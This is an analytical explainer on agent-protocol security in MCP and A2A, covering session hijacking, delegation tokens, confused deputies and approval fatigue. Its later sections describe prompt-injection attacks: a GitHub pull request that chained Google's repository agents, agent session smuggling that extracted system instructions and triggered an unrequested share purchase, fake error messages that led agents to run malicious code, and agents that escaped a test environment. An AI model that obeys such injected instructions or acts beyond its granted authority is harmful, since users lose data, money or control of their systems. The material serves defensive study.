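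Version 1.27.2 fixed this by recording who created each session. If anyone else presents the identifier, the server gives the same "not found" response as for a session that does not exist. The fix depends on how precisely the login identifies people. If a travel company's customers all share one login to the hotel's server, the server must also receive each customer's identity. Otherwise, the fix protects the travel company's sessions from other companies but does not protect its customers from each other.

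GitHub's *Insufficient Session Binding Allows SSE Stream Hijacking via Session ID Replay* (2026) describes a related flaw in the Ruby SDK. The server kept one outgoing stream per session. When an attacker connected with a leaked session identifier, the server replaced the victim's stream with the attacker's and sent all later results there. The victim stopped receiving updates, which a user could easily mistake for a network fault.

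The Python SDK already refused a second stream for the same session, so that attack failed there. It still accepted messages from other callers, because limiting streams does not verify who is sending requests. When GitHub published the Ruby advisory in March 2026, only two of the ten official MCP SDKs, those for C# and Go, tied sessions to users.

A server can prevent all of these attacks by checking the caller on every request. It verifies the access token, takes the user's identity from it, and looks for a session stored under both that identity and the session identifier. The client must not supply the identity separately, since an attacker could supply the victim's. This check fails if the attacker has also stolen the access token, unless the server requires the caller to prove that it holds a private key.

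### Why MCP dropped its sessions

In the revision of 28 July 2026, MCP's maintainers removed sessions from the protocol. Previously, the client and server began with an opening exchange. The server could then issue a session identifier, which the client had to send with each later request. Now every request contains what the server needs to process it, including the protocol version and the client's abilities. Clients still send login credentials with each request, as they did before.

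The reasons were mostly practical. In *Sessionless MCP via Explicit State Handles*, Alexander (2026) argued that nobody could predict what a session would correspond to. ChatGPT opened a new one for every tool call, while most desktop programs kept one open as long as they were running. If the hotel's reservation system stored a half-finished booking under the session, ChatGPT would lose it before the next call, and one of those desktop programs would share it between unrelated conversations. Sessions also made it harder to spread work across several computers, because each request had to reach the computer that held the session or a store that all the computers shared.

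Alexander's proposal includes a survey in which a language model classified 1,000 randomly chosen open-source MCP servers. Of these, 90% did not use session identifiers in their own code, 2.5% stored application data under them, and 0.5% attached login data to them. Taking over a session would therefore expose little on most of these servers, though commercial servers may differ.

A server that needs to store something between calls now creates a handle, an identifier for that one thing. In the hotel example, the hotel's agent asks the reservation system to hold a room and gets back a handle for that hold. The agent includes the handle when it later changes the dates or confirms the booking. MCP has no special field for handles, so the model reads the handle in one result and copies it into the next call.

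### Which attacks disappear, and which come back

Without protocol sessions, an attacker has no session identifier to steal and no message queue organized by that identifier. MCP's maintainers also removed the ability to resume a broken stream. Under the old rules, an attacker could send a request under the victim's identifier and then break the connection, and the victim's client might receive the result when it resumed the stream.

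Two further changes make intrusion harder. According to the Model Context Protocol project's changelog, a server's list of tools can no longer vary from one connection to another. Previously, an intruder might have switched on tools in someone else's session without that person's knowledge. The project's maintainers also now let a server question the user only while it is processing a request from that user's client, which rules out unprompted questions.

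Akamai, which sells internet security services, agrees that the revision eliminated hijacking of protocol sessions but warns that developers now have to build important security boundaries themselves. For example, suppose two hotels use the same reservation service and one finds the other's handle in a support ticket. If the service checks only the handle, that hotel can release the other's room. The Model Context Protocol project's current security guidance calls this "state handle hijacking". It forbids servers from treating possession of a handle as authentication and recommends storing each handle under the verified user's identity.

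The Python SDK lacked this same check, but one update to the SDK could protect every server that used its sessions. With handles, the developer of each server has to add the check for room holds, shopping baskets and anything else that has a handle, and each omission creates a new flaw.

Handles are also easier to leak. The old identifier travelled in a technical header, normally outside the model's context, whereas a handle appears in the conversation and can end up in saved chats, in instructions to other agents and on the clipboard. A prompt injection could also make the model send it to a stranger. Alexander replies that this exposes identifiers to more people but does not create a new kind of flaw, since leaked session identifiers were dangerous too. The address of a Google document, for instance, appears in browser histories, but Google still checks whether the visitor may open it.

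That reply is convincing for servers that require a login and check it properly. A server without a login can check only the handle, so anyone who copies the handle from a chat can use it until it expires. Alexander recommends at least 128 random bits and a limited lifetime for such handles. The change probably improves security on servers that check logins properly but weakens it on servers without logins.

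Even a correct check does not separate the same user's conversations from each other. The traveller's assistant may use the same login to plan a family holiday in one conversation and a business trip in another. A malicious instruction in one conversation could then make the assistant use a handle from the other, and the server would accept it because both the user and the handle are valid. To prevent this, the assistant's own software has to keep track of which handles belong to which conversation.

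Older servers will also remain in use for some time. Vaswani (2026), in *Migrate Sessions to Stateless Requests with MCP 2026-07-28*, explains that a developer who still needs sessions for old clients can run the old software alongside the new. Sessions on the old software can still be hijacked.

### Unfinished work in the client's hands

Sometimes a server has to ask a question in the middle of a job. Under the new rules, it can stop, send the question and attach a block of data that records how far it got. The client is supposed to return the block unchanged with its answer, and any of the server's computers can then continue the work. A dishonest client can edit the block before returning it.

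*Designing requestState for Multi Round-Trip Requests* (Körbächer, 2026) gives an example in which a server asks for confirmation before it deletes three files. The saved data lists the files and records that the job is at step one. A malicious client changes the step to two and replaces the file names with the name of a system file. The server then treats the deletion as already confirmed by the user and deletes the system file.

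MCP requires servers to protect the data against changes whenever it affects permissions, access to resources or the work itself. The server can do this by computing a short code from the data with a secret key and checking the code when the data comes back. Körbächer recommends several further precautions:

- encrypting anything the client should not read
- including the caller's identity and the important details of the original request
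- setting a short expiry time
- recording one-time actions, so that nobody can repeat them

The last precaution stops a replayed approval from causing a second charge. It requires the server to store a record of the original approval, so servers must keep some data between requests even when the protocol has no sessions.

### Access checks in A2A

A2A keeps its task and context identifiers, and version 1.0 requires the server to check the caller's rights on every operation, before running any database query that could reveal whether a task exists. The rule covers reading and cancelling tasks, subscribing to updates, and changing where the server sends notifications. However, AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* points out that the protocol leaves each agent to decide who has which rights.

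This freedom led to a dispute in March 2026. GitHub developer amit-raut reported in *SSRF via AgentCard URL and context ID Injection* that A2A's Python SDK accepted a context identifier from any caller who knew it. A stranger could then add messages to another user's conversation and influence what the model did next. A reviewer for the project replied that A2A does not require a context to belong to one user, and that the SDK could not impose a single rule on every developer.

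The reviewer is right that some contexts need several users. Two colleagues might plan a trip together, and A2A explicitly lets several clients follow the same task. But it would be safer for the SDK to restrict each context to its creator by default, because developers who haven't thought about the question currently get the more dangerous behaviour.

amit-raut proposed an optional check that records the first caller to use a context and rejects everyone else. An automated review found a gap in it. The record existed only in the computer's working memory, so after a restart, the first person to present an old identifier would become its new owner. Ownership records have to last at least as long as the conversations they protect.

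Operations that list tasks can reveal identifiers to people who did not have them, so they need special care. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-52870* (2026), an experimental feature of MCP's Python SDK let any client read and cancel other clients' tasks. OSV's *CVE-2026-57494* (2026) records that in AgenticMail, a service that gives agents email addresses and phone numbers, an agent with few privileges could list another agent's waiting tasks by supplying that agent's name.

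MCP's maintainers responded to this risk by removing the listing operation, because they saw no safe way to limit it without sessions. A2A added a listing operation in version 1.0 but requires the server to return only tasks that the caller is allowed to see. A2A's approach is more convenient but relies on every server to apply the limit correctly.

### Reconnecting after a failure

If the assistant loses its connection while the hotel's agent is working, the A2A task continues. The assistant can open a new stream, and the first item it receives must be the current state of the task, so that it doesn't miss a change made between asking for the state and starting to receive updates. If the task has already ended, the server refuses the new stream and the assistant fetches the result with an ordinary request. If the assistant has also lost the task identifier, it can find it in the list of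 its own tasks. The Agentic AI Foundation considers this list one of the most useful additions in version 1.0.

The server should check permissions again at this point, in case the traveller has since blocked a stolen phone that still has the right identifier.

When a connection breaks in MCP, the client now loses the response and has to send the request again with a new request identifier. This is harmless when the hotel's agent is looking up prices. But if the connection fails after the reservation system books a room and before the confirmation arrives, repeating the request may book a second room. Vaswani warns that removing sessions does not make calls safe to repeat. The new request identifier does not help the server spot the duplicate, so both requests should contain the same reference, such as the handle for the room hold.

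The same problem can occur in A2A. Servers may use message identifiers to detect duplicates, but the protocol does not require this. An assistant that gets no reply after approving a charge should therefore fetch the task's state before resending the approval.

### Forged and misdirected notifications

Anyone who discovers the web address that the assistant registered for updates can send a false notice, for example that the hotel has cancelled the booking and needs a new payment. The assistant therefore has to check the credential in each notice. The A2A Protocol specification recommends a separate credential for each notification address, so that one leak does not expose other tasks. The assistant can reduce the risk further by treating a notice only as a signal to fetch the task from the hotel's known address.

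If the server fails to check who is changing the settings, an intruder can also register an additional address for the traveller's task and receive its notifications. The real assistant still receives its own updates, so it may not notice. A2A keeps each address active until the task ends or somebody deletes the address, so blocking the intruder's login does not by itself stop the leak. The assistant can ask for the list of registered addresses and delete any it does not recognise.

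The hotel is also at risk because the client chooses the address. A malicious client could enter the address of a computer inside the hotel's private network, and the hotel's server would then send requests to a machine the client could not reach directly. A2A recommends that servers reject private addresses and, where practical, allow only approved ones.

A genuine notice may also arrive twice, because the hotel's agent resends it if it gets no acknowledgement. The assistant has to recognise the duplicate and ignore it.

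### Expiry, and ending a session everywhere

A server often can't tell whether a user has closed the app, lost the connection or just stepped away. Alexander notes that servers relied on time limits for this reason even when MCP had sessions. A shopping basket might expire after 24 hours without use, for example. But a thief can keep a stolen session alive by using it once a day, so sensitive sessions also need a maximum total lifetime.

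A2A lets each agent choose when to delete old contexts and recommends that it publish the policy. AGNTCY notes that the protocol does not define how long an approval stays valid or how to withdraw it. A permission to charge the traveller could therefore remain valid after the task that required it has ended, unless the company that issued it set a limit. The next section covers what such permissions can contain.

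Ending a session early is harder when several agents take part. Suppose the traveller cancels the booking while the payment agent is offline. The assistant sends a cancellation to the hotel's agent, but A2A does not guarantee that it will succeed, because the task may already be complete. The hotel's agent then has to cancel a separate task with the payment agent, which it can't do while that agent is offline. A dishonest hotel might not try to cancel the payment task at all.

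The assistant can safely repeat its cancellation request, since under A2A repeating it has the same effect as sending it once. But if the hotel has already cancelled and deleted the task, the repeated request may return a "task not found" error. A caller without access would get the same error, so the assistant can't treat it as confirmation that the task was cancelled.

Time limits can end parts of a session that a message can't reach. The limits in this table are examples for the hotel booking, and A2A does not prescribe them.

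| Party | What may still be active | What ends it if no message arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Traveller's assistant | An address that accepts notices about the booking | The assistant stops accepting notices for this task as soon as the traveller cancels |
| Hotel's agent | The room hold and the task with the payment agent | The hold expires after 30 minutes, and the hotel's agent keeps trying to cancel the payment task |
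| Payment agent | The approval for one charge of $540 | The approval expires after ten minutes |

With these limits, the payment agent will refuse the charge if it comes back online after 15 minutes, even though it never received the cancellation. A legitimate booking will also fail after the same delay, and the traveller will have to approve the charge again. A shorter limit reduces the danger from lost cancellations but makes these failures more common. If the payment agent charged the card just before it went offline, no time limit can undo the charge, and the traveller will need a refund.

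Closing the session also leaves any instruction that an intruder planted in the stored history, which the hotel has to repair separately.

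## What may each agent do on someone else's behalf?

Even if nobody has hijacked the session, the hotel's real agent may ask the payment agent for $900 after the traveller agreed to pay $540. If the payment agent charges the card because it recognises the hotel, the hotel receives more than the traveller authorised.

Security engineers would call the payment agent a confused deputy, a program with legitimate authority that is led to use it for someone who lacks that authority. Norm Hardy coined the term in 1988 for a compiler that had permission to write to a protected directory. A user asked it to save output under the name of the billing file, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

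This can happen even if the hotel is honest, because a malicious guest review could have made the hotel's agent ask for $900. In either case, the payment agent needs evidence of what the traveller approved and must compare each charge with that evidence.

### From the traveller's consent to the charge

OAuth access tokens can carry this evidence. Suppose a travel platform runs an authorisation server, and the hotel and the payment company both accept its tokens. The booking starts at 14:00.

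The traveller logs in on the server's own page, sees a request for the assistant to reserve one room and spend under $600, and approves it. The server gives the assistant a one-time code. The assistant then proves its own identity and exchanges the code for an access token.

Somebody first has to turn "find me a room for under $600" into a precise permission. Kasselman and colleagues call the original request a mission and leave its translation into permissions outside their draft. If a model does the translating, the permissions it requests may be too broad, and the traveller may be the only one who could notice.

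Next, the assistant chooses the room at $540. It uses token exchange, an OAuth standard from 2020, to send its token back to the server and receive a narrower one for this hotel and this price. If it sent the hotel its original token, the hotel could show that it had permission to charge almost $600. The hotel's agent later makes its own exchange to get a token for the payment agent. Kasselman and colleagues warn against forwarding a received token to another service, because each extra holder adds another chance for the token to be stolen.

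The fields in a token are called claims. These are the main claims in the three tokens:

| Claim | Token the assistant receives | Token the assistant sends to the hotel's agent | Token the hotel's agent sends to the payment agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principal ("sub") | Traveller | Traveller | Traveller |
| Acting agent ("client_id" or "act") | Assistant | Assistant | Hotel's agent, with the assistant listed as the previous actor |
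| Intended recipient ("aud") | The platform's server | Hotel's agent | Payment agent |
| Permission ("authorization_details") | Reserve one room; make one hotel payment under $600 | Reserve this room; take one payment of $540 | Charge $540 once, payable to this hotel |
| Key the sender must hold ("cnf") | Assistant's | Assistant's | Hotel agent's |
| Expiry ("exp") | 15:00 | 14:20 | 14:15 |

The payment agent checks the server's signature, the recipient and the expiry time. It also makes the hotel's agent prove it holds the right key. Then it compares the requested charge with the permission, so a request for $900 fails whether the hotel is dishonest or its agent has been tricked.

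At each exchange, the server must not give a hop more authority than the previous hop had. Here the spending limit goes from under $600 to $540 and stays there. Engineers call this narrowing "attenuation." *Transaction Tokens* (Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman, 2026), a draft standard discussed below, also requires the server to refuse a request if it can't find out what the original token allowed.

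The rule applies to each token separately, not to their total. If the assistant exchanged its first token three times, for three hotels at $540 each, every exchange would stay within the $600 limit, but the traveller could pay $1,620. The "one payment" limit works only if the server records that it has already issued a token for a payment, and the payment agent records that it has already made the charge. Delegation standards tend not to cover this record-keeping. *DAAP* (Kumar, 2026), for example, proposes attenuated delegation by token exchange but excludes payments and budget ledgers.

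### When each company has its own server

The hotel and the payment company would probably run separate authorisation servers. The OAuth group's solution is identity chaining. The hotel's agent exchanges its token at the hotel's server for a signed grant, then presents the grant to the payment company's server, which decides what token to issue. According to the IETF's *OAuth Chaining/TxnTok Impl Status* (2026), the IETF's steering group had approved this specification by June 2026, and it was waiting for final editing.

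This works well between companies that trust each other's servers, but it doesn't protect the traveller from a dishonest hotel, which could have its own server sign a grant for $900. The payment company therefore needs proof from a server chosen by the traveller, or an approval signed with a key the hotel doesn't control.

### Does a downstream agent sometimes need more rights?

At the IETF's Vienna meeting in July, Justin Richer pointed out that attenuation is often "an expansion of rights within a limited scope". In the hotel booking, the payment agent has to read the card number and use the card network. The traveller's assistant and the hotel's agent can't do either. If agents could have only the rights their callers had, the payment agent couldn't charge the card.

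The rule holds if it covers only the authority that comes from the traveller. The payment agent also has authority from the payment company, which may be much wider. It should act only where the two overlap. The company allows it to charge millions of cards, but the traveller allows only one charge of $540 to this hotel, so it should make only that charge. A confused deputy checks only its own authority and uses it for anyone who asks.

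A harder case arises if the hotel also wants to block $200 on the card as a deposit, which brings the total to $740. The request may be reasonable, but nobody in the chain has permission for it, so no exchange should produce a token that allows it. The request has to go back to the traveller. AGNTCY, an open-source project for agent infrastructure, explains that A2A lets an agent pause in the middle of a task and ask for authorisation. The hotel's agent pauses its task, the assistant then pauses its own, and the agents pass the request up the chain to the traveller.

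It may also be hard for a server to determine which of two permissions is broader. Permission to "book", for example, may include payment at one company but not at another. Tulshibagwale and colleagues acknowledge that the permissions a company uses internally can differ in wording and meaning from those it gives to outsiders. Somebody has to write the translation between them, and a mistake in it can expand an agent's rights even if the server follows the rule exactly.

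### Standing credentials, transaction tokens and access per task

Many companies avoid this work by giving an agent a standing credential, such as a long-lived API key that lets the hotel charge any guest. This takes little effort because the two companies set it up only once. But the credential records only that the hotel may take payments, not what a particular traveller approved.

AGNTCY's Identity Service makes standing authority more precise. Administrators name the tools an agent may use and can require approval for some of them. The service checks these rules at every call, so a change can take effect on the next call without waiting for a token to expire. AGNTCY calls this task-based access control, which is slightly misleading because the rules belong to the agent and don't vary with the task. AGNTCY itself classes them as standing authority.

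Transaction tokens are for work that passes through several programs inside one company. When the assistant's request reaches the hotel's gateway, the gateway exchanges the assistant's token for a transaction token, which names the traveller and fixes the details of the request. The hotel's programs pass it along unchanged, and each can check that the request is still for one room at $540, so an intruder who takes over one program can't raise the amount without being detected. The token lasts minutes at most (six in the draft's example).

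Tulshibagwale and colleagues acknowledge two weaknesses. A thief who copies an unexpired transaction token can reuse it, unless each program keeps a record of the tokens it has already received. Also, a replacement token must not permit more actions than the old one, but it may last longer. The draft recommends limiting the number of replacements, because a token that an agent can keep renewing isn't really short-lived.

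Raut (2026), in *Transaction Tokens For Agents*, adds information about the agents involved. If the hotel's booking agent takes over a request from the traveller's assistant, the token service issues a replacement with these claims:

- The principal is still the traveller, and the agent that the traveller authorised is still the assistant.
- The originator, the agent that started the chain, is still the assistant.
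- The current actor changes from the assistant to the booking agent.
- The hop count rises from one to two.
- The minimum assurance level, an optional field, stays at "low" because the hotel can't inspect the assistant, even though it rates its own booking agent "high".

The last field addresses what Raut calls identity laundering, where an unverified outside agent gets around the rules by working through a trusted internal one. The hotel's reservation system could refuse to export its guest list whenever the chain includes a low-assurance agent, even if the hotel's own booking agent makes the request. The token service prevents endless loops by rejecting requests whose hop count exceeds a set limit. Both fields are accurate only if every agent asks for a replacement token before it calls the next program. Raut recommends this in general but requires it only where a company enforces such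 limits.

Per-task access would tie a permission to one A2A task. AGNTCY published a sample token for an agent that wants to restart a company's payment service. The token lists the person who gave approval, the chain of agents, the key, the task identifier, the one permitted action and the one service it applies to. AGNTCY's software does not issue such tokens yet.

Per-task access depends on knowing which operation the sender wants, but an A2A message has no field for this, so the payment agent has to work out from ordinary text that the hotel wants a charge. AGNTCY proposes an extension in which the sender declares the operation. Since a dishonest sender can declare anything, the declaration may restrict the sender's existing permissions but not add to them. If the hotel's agent declares a charge of $540 and then asks for $900, the payment agent can refuse immediately.

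As evidence for its case, AGNTCY cites an OpenAI evaluation in which agents solving a security benchmark broke out of their test environment and reached systems at the AI company Hugging Face. AGNTCY blames the breach on giving authority to the agent instead of the task. The example is weaker than it looks, because the agents escaped through a previously unknown software flaw, and a narrower token limits an agent's access only on systems that check the token.

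| Approach | What it can express | What it costs | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing credentials | Which agent may use which service or tool | Little to set up; one theft or trick can affect every customer | In wide use; OAuth 2.0 dates from 2012 |
| Transaction tokens | Who started a request and its fixed details, within one company | A token service that every request depends on | Working-group draft, due to go to the IETF's steering group in December |
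| Raut's extension for agents | The above, plus the first and current agent, the number of hops and the weakest assurance level | A new token at each agent; ideally a register of agents | Individual draft, expired on 23 November |
| Access per task | One action on one resource for one task, with an end | A decision and a token for each task; changes to every service that checks them | No standard; AGNTCY's working group is writing a profile |

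There are several alternatives. *OAuth 2.0 Delegated Authorization* (Liu and Li, 2026) proposes subordinate tokens with a subset of the original rights. *Chain Delegation for OAuth 2.0 Access Tokens* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes recording every delegation in a verifiable chain, which would also show the agents between the first and the last. According to the IETF's *Minutes interim-2026-oauth-03* (2026), George Fletcher used an AI model to search for drafts on agents and delegation and found 32 from the previous six months, seven of which dealt with the mechanics of delegation.

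Fletcher, who co-wrote the transaction token draft, told the June meeting that naming a principal and one acting agent is not enough. Dick Hardt went further and argued that OAuth has the wrong foundation for agents. His own protocol, AAuth, had three deployments at the time. Pieter Kasselman, who also co-wrote the transaction token draft, wanted to separate quick repairs to existing systems from replacements that could take nearly a decade. The IETF (2026) lists agents that work across several organisations as a topic in a draft charter for the OAuth group, so this part of the work has barely begun. A company that needs delegation now would do best to use token exchange with exact amounts and short expiry times, because the standard already exists.

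### How one agent commanded another in Google's repository

Dan Lisichkin of the security company Pillar found a confused deputy in the public code repository of Google's Agent Development Kit, which developers use to build agents in Python. The repository is on GitHub, where anyone can report a problem (an "issue") or propose a change to the code (a "pull request"). Google's team ran several AI agents there to help with the work (Lisichkin, 2026, *I'll Just Call You*).

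One agent sorted incoming pull requests. It could only read, label and comment on them, but it posted its comments through adk-bot, a user account with the collaborator role. Another agent, based on Google's Gemini, followed instructions in comments, but only from users with a trusted role, such as collaborator.

Lisichkin wrote a pull request that presented an order to the Gemini agent as a normal step in the project's contribution process. The sorting agent had ignored simpler versions, but this time it copied the order into a comment. Because the comment came from a trusted account, the software that passed orders to the Gemini agent started the agent, which followed the outsider's instructions.

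Pillar describes this as the first practical case of one agent exploiting another in a real production system. The setup was in production, but Lisichkin ran this attack in a copy of it, with a personal account in place of adk-bot. Another researcher had already made the sorting agent post a harmless marker on Google's live repository, so the first half of the attack had worked there too.

The Gemini agent was supposed to use only a limited set of GitHub functions. A missing setting let it run any command on its machine, including ones that read the access token for its job. That token couldn't change the code, but it could edit other people's comments and submit approving reviews. An attacker could have used it to fake a record showing that a maintainer had asked for an automatic review of a malicious change and that the review had found nothing wrong.

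Lisichkin reported this on 2 June 2026. Google's reward panel decided on 9 July not to pay, because a maintainer would still have to merge the malicious change and the panel doesn't reward attacks that depend on deceiving a person. It gave Lisichkin an honourable mention, and Google tightened the repository's security. The attack did need a maintainer to merge the change, but the maintainer would have read the forged history before deciding, so this last safeguard was weaker than it appeared.

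Within days of the discovery, Google's team had added two more agents with the same weakness. One analysed new issues from the public and commented as adk-bot. The other wrote code to fix an issue when a trusted account told it to. An outsider could therefore use the first agent to start the second. The second agent was allowed to run only two programs, but one of them could launch others, so an attacker could run any command. The machine running this agent also held adk-bot's long-lived token and a key to a Google Cloud project.

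Lisichkin could not tell from public information whether the adk-bot token allowed changes to the main code. Google rated the impact as reduced because code goes through a further internal review before it reaches Google's own codebase. Google confirmed that the cloud key gave access to services including Vertex AI, its platform for AI models, in a project used only to manage GitHub. The team had removed the affected workflows by 2 July, and Google confirmed the fix on 21 July. It had not yet decided on a reward for this second report when Pillar published on 3 August.

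In both cases, the check covered only which account had posted a comment, not who had caused it to be posted. Outsiders had no right to command the privileged agents, so those agents should not have obeyed a comment that an agent wrote at an outsider's request. Raut's assurance level expresses this idea, but GitHub comments have no such field. A simpler repair is to give the public-facing agent an account that the privileged agents don't obey. Lisichkin recommends giving agents their own identities with narrow rights instead of user accounts with broad ones.

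### When human approval helps

Google's panel relied on a person to stop the attack, and many agent systems do the same. Approval is most useful for actions that are rare, expensive or hard to undo, and when the person sees enough detail to judge them. A traveller can easily decide about "$540, non-refundable, Friday to Sunday, at this hotel". A request such as "The agent needs permission to continue" leaves out the details they need to decide, and most people would probably accept it to get their room.

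Too many approval requests cause approval fatigue, the habit of accepting without reading. Suppose, for illustration, that the assistant asks 30 times during a booking, one request is harmful, and the traveller reads only one in five. The harmful request then has an 80% chance of being accepted unread. Adding another confirmation can make a system less safe because it adds to this fatigue. An assistant that can look up prices, hold a room, and spend up to a fixed limit without asking needs to interrupt only for exceptions such as the $200 deposit.

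The approval also has to reach the service that acts on it. If the traveller clicks "OK" in the assistant's window, the payment agent has only the assistant's report of the click, and a compromised assistant could report a click that never happened. Kasselman and colleagues therefore forbid agents to treat a click in their own interface as sufficient authorisation. The authorisation server should ask the traveller directly, for example through an app on the traveller's phone, and then issue a token for the approved action. They note that the existing OpenID standard for such requests doesn't fit well when an agent needs approval in the middle of a job.

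In a proposal to the IETF's OAuth discussion list, the service that is about to act, such as the payment agent, starts the process by issuing a challenge for one particular operation. The client takes the challenge to an authorisation server, which gets any approval it needs and returns a transaction token as evidence. The payment agent could then require approval for a $740 charge even if the hotel's agent had determined that none was necessary.

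The agent requesting permission can still mislead the person who approves it. In A2A, that agent writes the message explaining why it needs permission, so a dishonest hotel could describe a $200 fee as a refundable deposit. AGNTCY suggests showing the approver both the original goal and the specific action, because neither is enough alone. For a payment, the server should take the amount, recipient and refund terms from fixed fields and display the hotel's explanation separately, labelled as the hotel's claim. If the traveller doesn't answer in time, the server should refuse the charge, even if the traveller loses the room.

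## What can a malicious partner do inside a properly secured session?

Suppose all the protections work. The assistant has reached the hotel's real agent, nobody else can read or change the messages, no outsider can join the session, and the payment agent will charge only the $540 that the traveller approved. A dishonest or compromised hotel agent passes all these checks. It can still ask for information it doesn't need, and send text that makes the assistant's model do something the traveller never requested.

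### Why a long conversation helps an attacker

A malicious partner gets a reply to every message and can use it to write the next one. If a traveller's assistant refuses to give a hotel's agent the traveller's home address, the agent can ask for a postcode for the parking permit, and if that fails, ask which airport the traveller is flying from. Someone who hides a command in a web page usually sees no reply and has to guess what the visiting agent is working on, which tools it has and which wording its model will follow.

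A malicious partner can also exploit the stored history. Suppose the hotel's agent mentions in its third message that the assistant will be approving any extras, and the assistant doesn't object. By the tenth message, that sentence is in the record the model reads before each step, and the model may treat it as something the two sides agreed on. A run of accurate, useful answers from the hotel's agent probably also makes the model more likely to accept its next request.

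An attacker can also split a request into pieces that look harmless. *SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 197 works on the security of multi-agent systems. One of these, on "conjunctive" prompt attacks, tested fragments of a prompt separately and together, and found that harmless fragments can become harmful when combined. Another showed that truthful reports can lead a group of agents to a false conclusion. Likewise, a hotel's agent could use only true statements to describe every drawback of the refundable room and none of the other room's.

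### Agent session smuggling

In October 2025, Palo Alto Networks' research team, Unit 42, published an attack that combines these advantages and named it agent session smuggling. A client agent sends a normal request. Before answering, the remote agent sends extra instructions or questions, which the client's model handles as part of the task. The remote agent then returns the answer the client requested.

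Unit 42 built two demonstrations with the same pair of agents. The client was a financial assistant that could look up a user's investments and buy shares. The remote agent was a malicious research assistant that supplied market news.

In one demonstration, the user asked the financial assistant for their investment portfolio and profile, and then for a briefing on AI market news. The financial assistant passed the news request to the research assistant, which replied with a series of clarifying questions. Each question seemed harmless, but the financial assistant's answers gradually revealed its system instructions (the developer's standing orders to the model), its list of tools, each tool's technical description, and the user's earlier conversation. All 17 activity log entries between the request for news and the final briefing were part of this exchange.

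In the other demonstration, the user again wanted news, but the research assistant told the financial assistant that the request needed some additional processing. The financial assistant then used its share-buying tool to buy 10 shares that the user had not asked for. The exchange took four log entries. The attacker had to know which tools the financial assistant had, but could have learned this from public information or from the questions in the demonstration described above.

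In both cases the user received the news briefing. Unit 42 saw the intermediate steps because it used a developer interface that shows every internal action. An ordinary chat window would probably have shown only the request and the briefing, so the user would have learned of the purchase from a later account statement, if at all.

Unit 42 ran both demonstrations between agents it had set up itself. It doesn't report how many attempts they took, so the attack might work nearly every time or only occasionally. Unit 42 had not seen the attack used against real victims. It also doesn't claim a flaw in A2A, and argues that the same technique would work over any protocol that lets agents remember a conversation.

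The financial assistant's design probably mattered as much as the research assistant's skill. The financial assistant read a stranger's messages in the same context that held the user's portfolio, and it could buy shares without asking anyone. If it had handled the news request in a fresh context, with no purchase tool and no earlier conversation, the same questions would have produced little of value.

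### Is MCP less exposed?

Unit 42 argues that an attack like this is impossible over MCP because MCP servers generally keep no history between tool calls, and most run fixed programs instead of AI models. A malicious A2A agent, by contrast, can remember what the client said and adjust its next message.

This is a fair description of ordinary MCP servers. Few of the servers in Alexander's survey used sessions, and the July 2026 revision removed sessions from the protocol.

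Even with a stateless protocol, an attacker who runs a server can record every call, recognise a returning user by their login or by a handle, and use a language model to write the replies. The current version of MCP also lets a server pause in the middle of a job to send a question. According to Akamai, this version also added asynchronous tasks, which run in the background while the client does other things.

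*Jumping the line* (2025), by the security company Trail of Bits, explains that a malicious MCP server can change a model's behaviour before the user has approved any tool call, because the client loads the server's tool descriptions into the model's context as soon as it connects. A malicious description can also make the model carry messages between servers that are supposed to be isolated from each other.

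Unit 42's comparison of the two protocols further weakens its claim. It lists a known attack on MCP that uses tool parameters to collect data the tool doesn't need, such as the conversation history. The research assistant obtained the same kind of data by asking questions.

The remaining difference is one of degree. An A2A client is designed to take questions from its partner in ordinary language and answer them with a model, so a long series of questions looks normal. A currency converter that asked 17 questions about the user's finances would look strange, at least to a developer reading the log.

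### Do agents trust other agents too readily?

Unit 42 also argues that agents tend to trust the agents they work with. Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025), in *The Dark Side of LLMs*, measured this by trying to make 18 models install malicious software on a test machine. They delivered the command in three ways:

- A user typed it directly to an agent that could run commands. Seventeen of the 18 models (94.4%) ran it.
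- A document that the agent looked up contained it as hidden text. Fifteen models (83.3%) ran it.
- One agent read the document and passed the command to a second agent, which had access to the machine. All 18 models (100%) ran it.

Llama 4 refused the command when it came from the user or the document but ran it when it came from another agent. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 refused it only when it came from the document. Lupinacci and colleagues conclude that models apply weaker safety rules to other agents than to people.

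Lupinacci and colleagues tried six versions of the prompt up to three times each on every model and classed a model as vulnerable if any run succeeded, so the percentages are shares of models rather than of attempts. A model that failed in only one run out of ten would have an 85% chance of failing at least once in 18 runs. The difference between 83.3% and 100% is three models, each of which needed to fail only once.

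Those three results also have another explanation. The second agent's only job was to carry out the first agent's instructions. It also received only the command, without the persuasive text around it in the document, which might have aroused suspicion. A fairer test would have given the second agent the same bare command from a person and from an agent. The experiment still shows that a refusal in one setting is poor evidence of safety in another, which matters for companies that test their agents only in conversation with people.

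The two agents also belonged to the same system and owner. A hotel's agent and a traveller's assistant would not, and the assistant's developer could instruct it to treat the hotel's messages with suspicion. Lupinacci and colleagues deliberately kept their instructions minimal, so their results don't show how much such a warning would help.

### Attacks through false error messages

When several agents share a job, a coordinating agent usually decides which of them acts next, based on their reports. In *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025) attacked these decisions instead of openly ordering any agent to do something. They call the method control-flow hijacking.

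In the simplest example, a user asks to see a file, and the coordinator sends a file-reading agent to open it. The file contains a fake error message saying that the file can't be viewed and has to be run as a program. The file-reading agent reports this as an ordinary problem. The coordinator, trying to finish the user's task, then tells another agent to run the file, and the code inside gives the attacker control of the computer.

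Triedman and colleagues tested three published systems with versions of GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, running each combination of settings ten times. In the main test, a web page led the agents to download a malicious file. For comparison, they also tried older prompt injections and simply asked the agents to run malicious code. The table gives the average success rates reported in the paper:

| System | False error message | Older prompt injections | Direct request |
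|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen with the Magentic-One coordinator | 58% | 0% | 26% |
| AutoGen with the Selector coordinator | 64% | Not reported | 1% |
| AutoGen with agents in a fixed order | 58% | 1% | 6% |
| Crew AI | 53% | 0% | 0% |
| MetaGPT | 45% | 0% | 50% |

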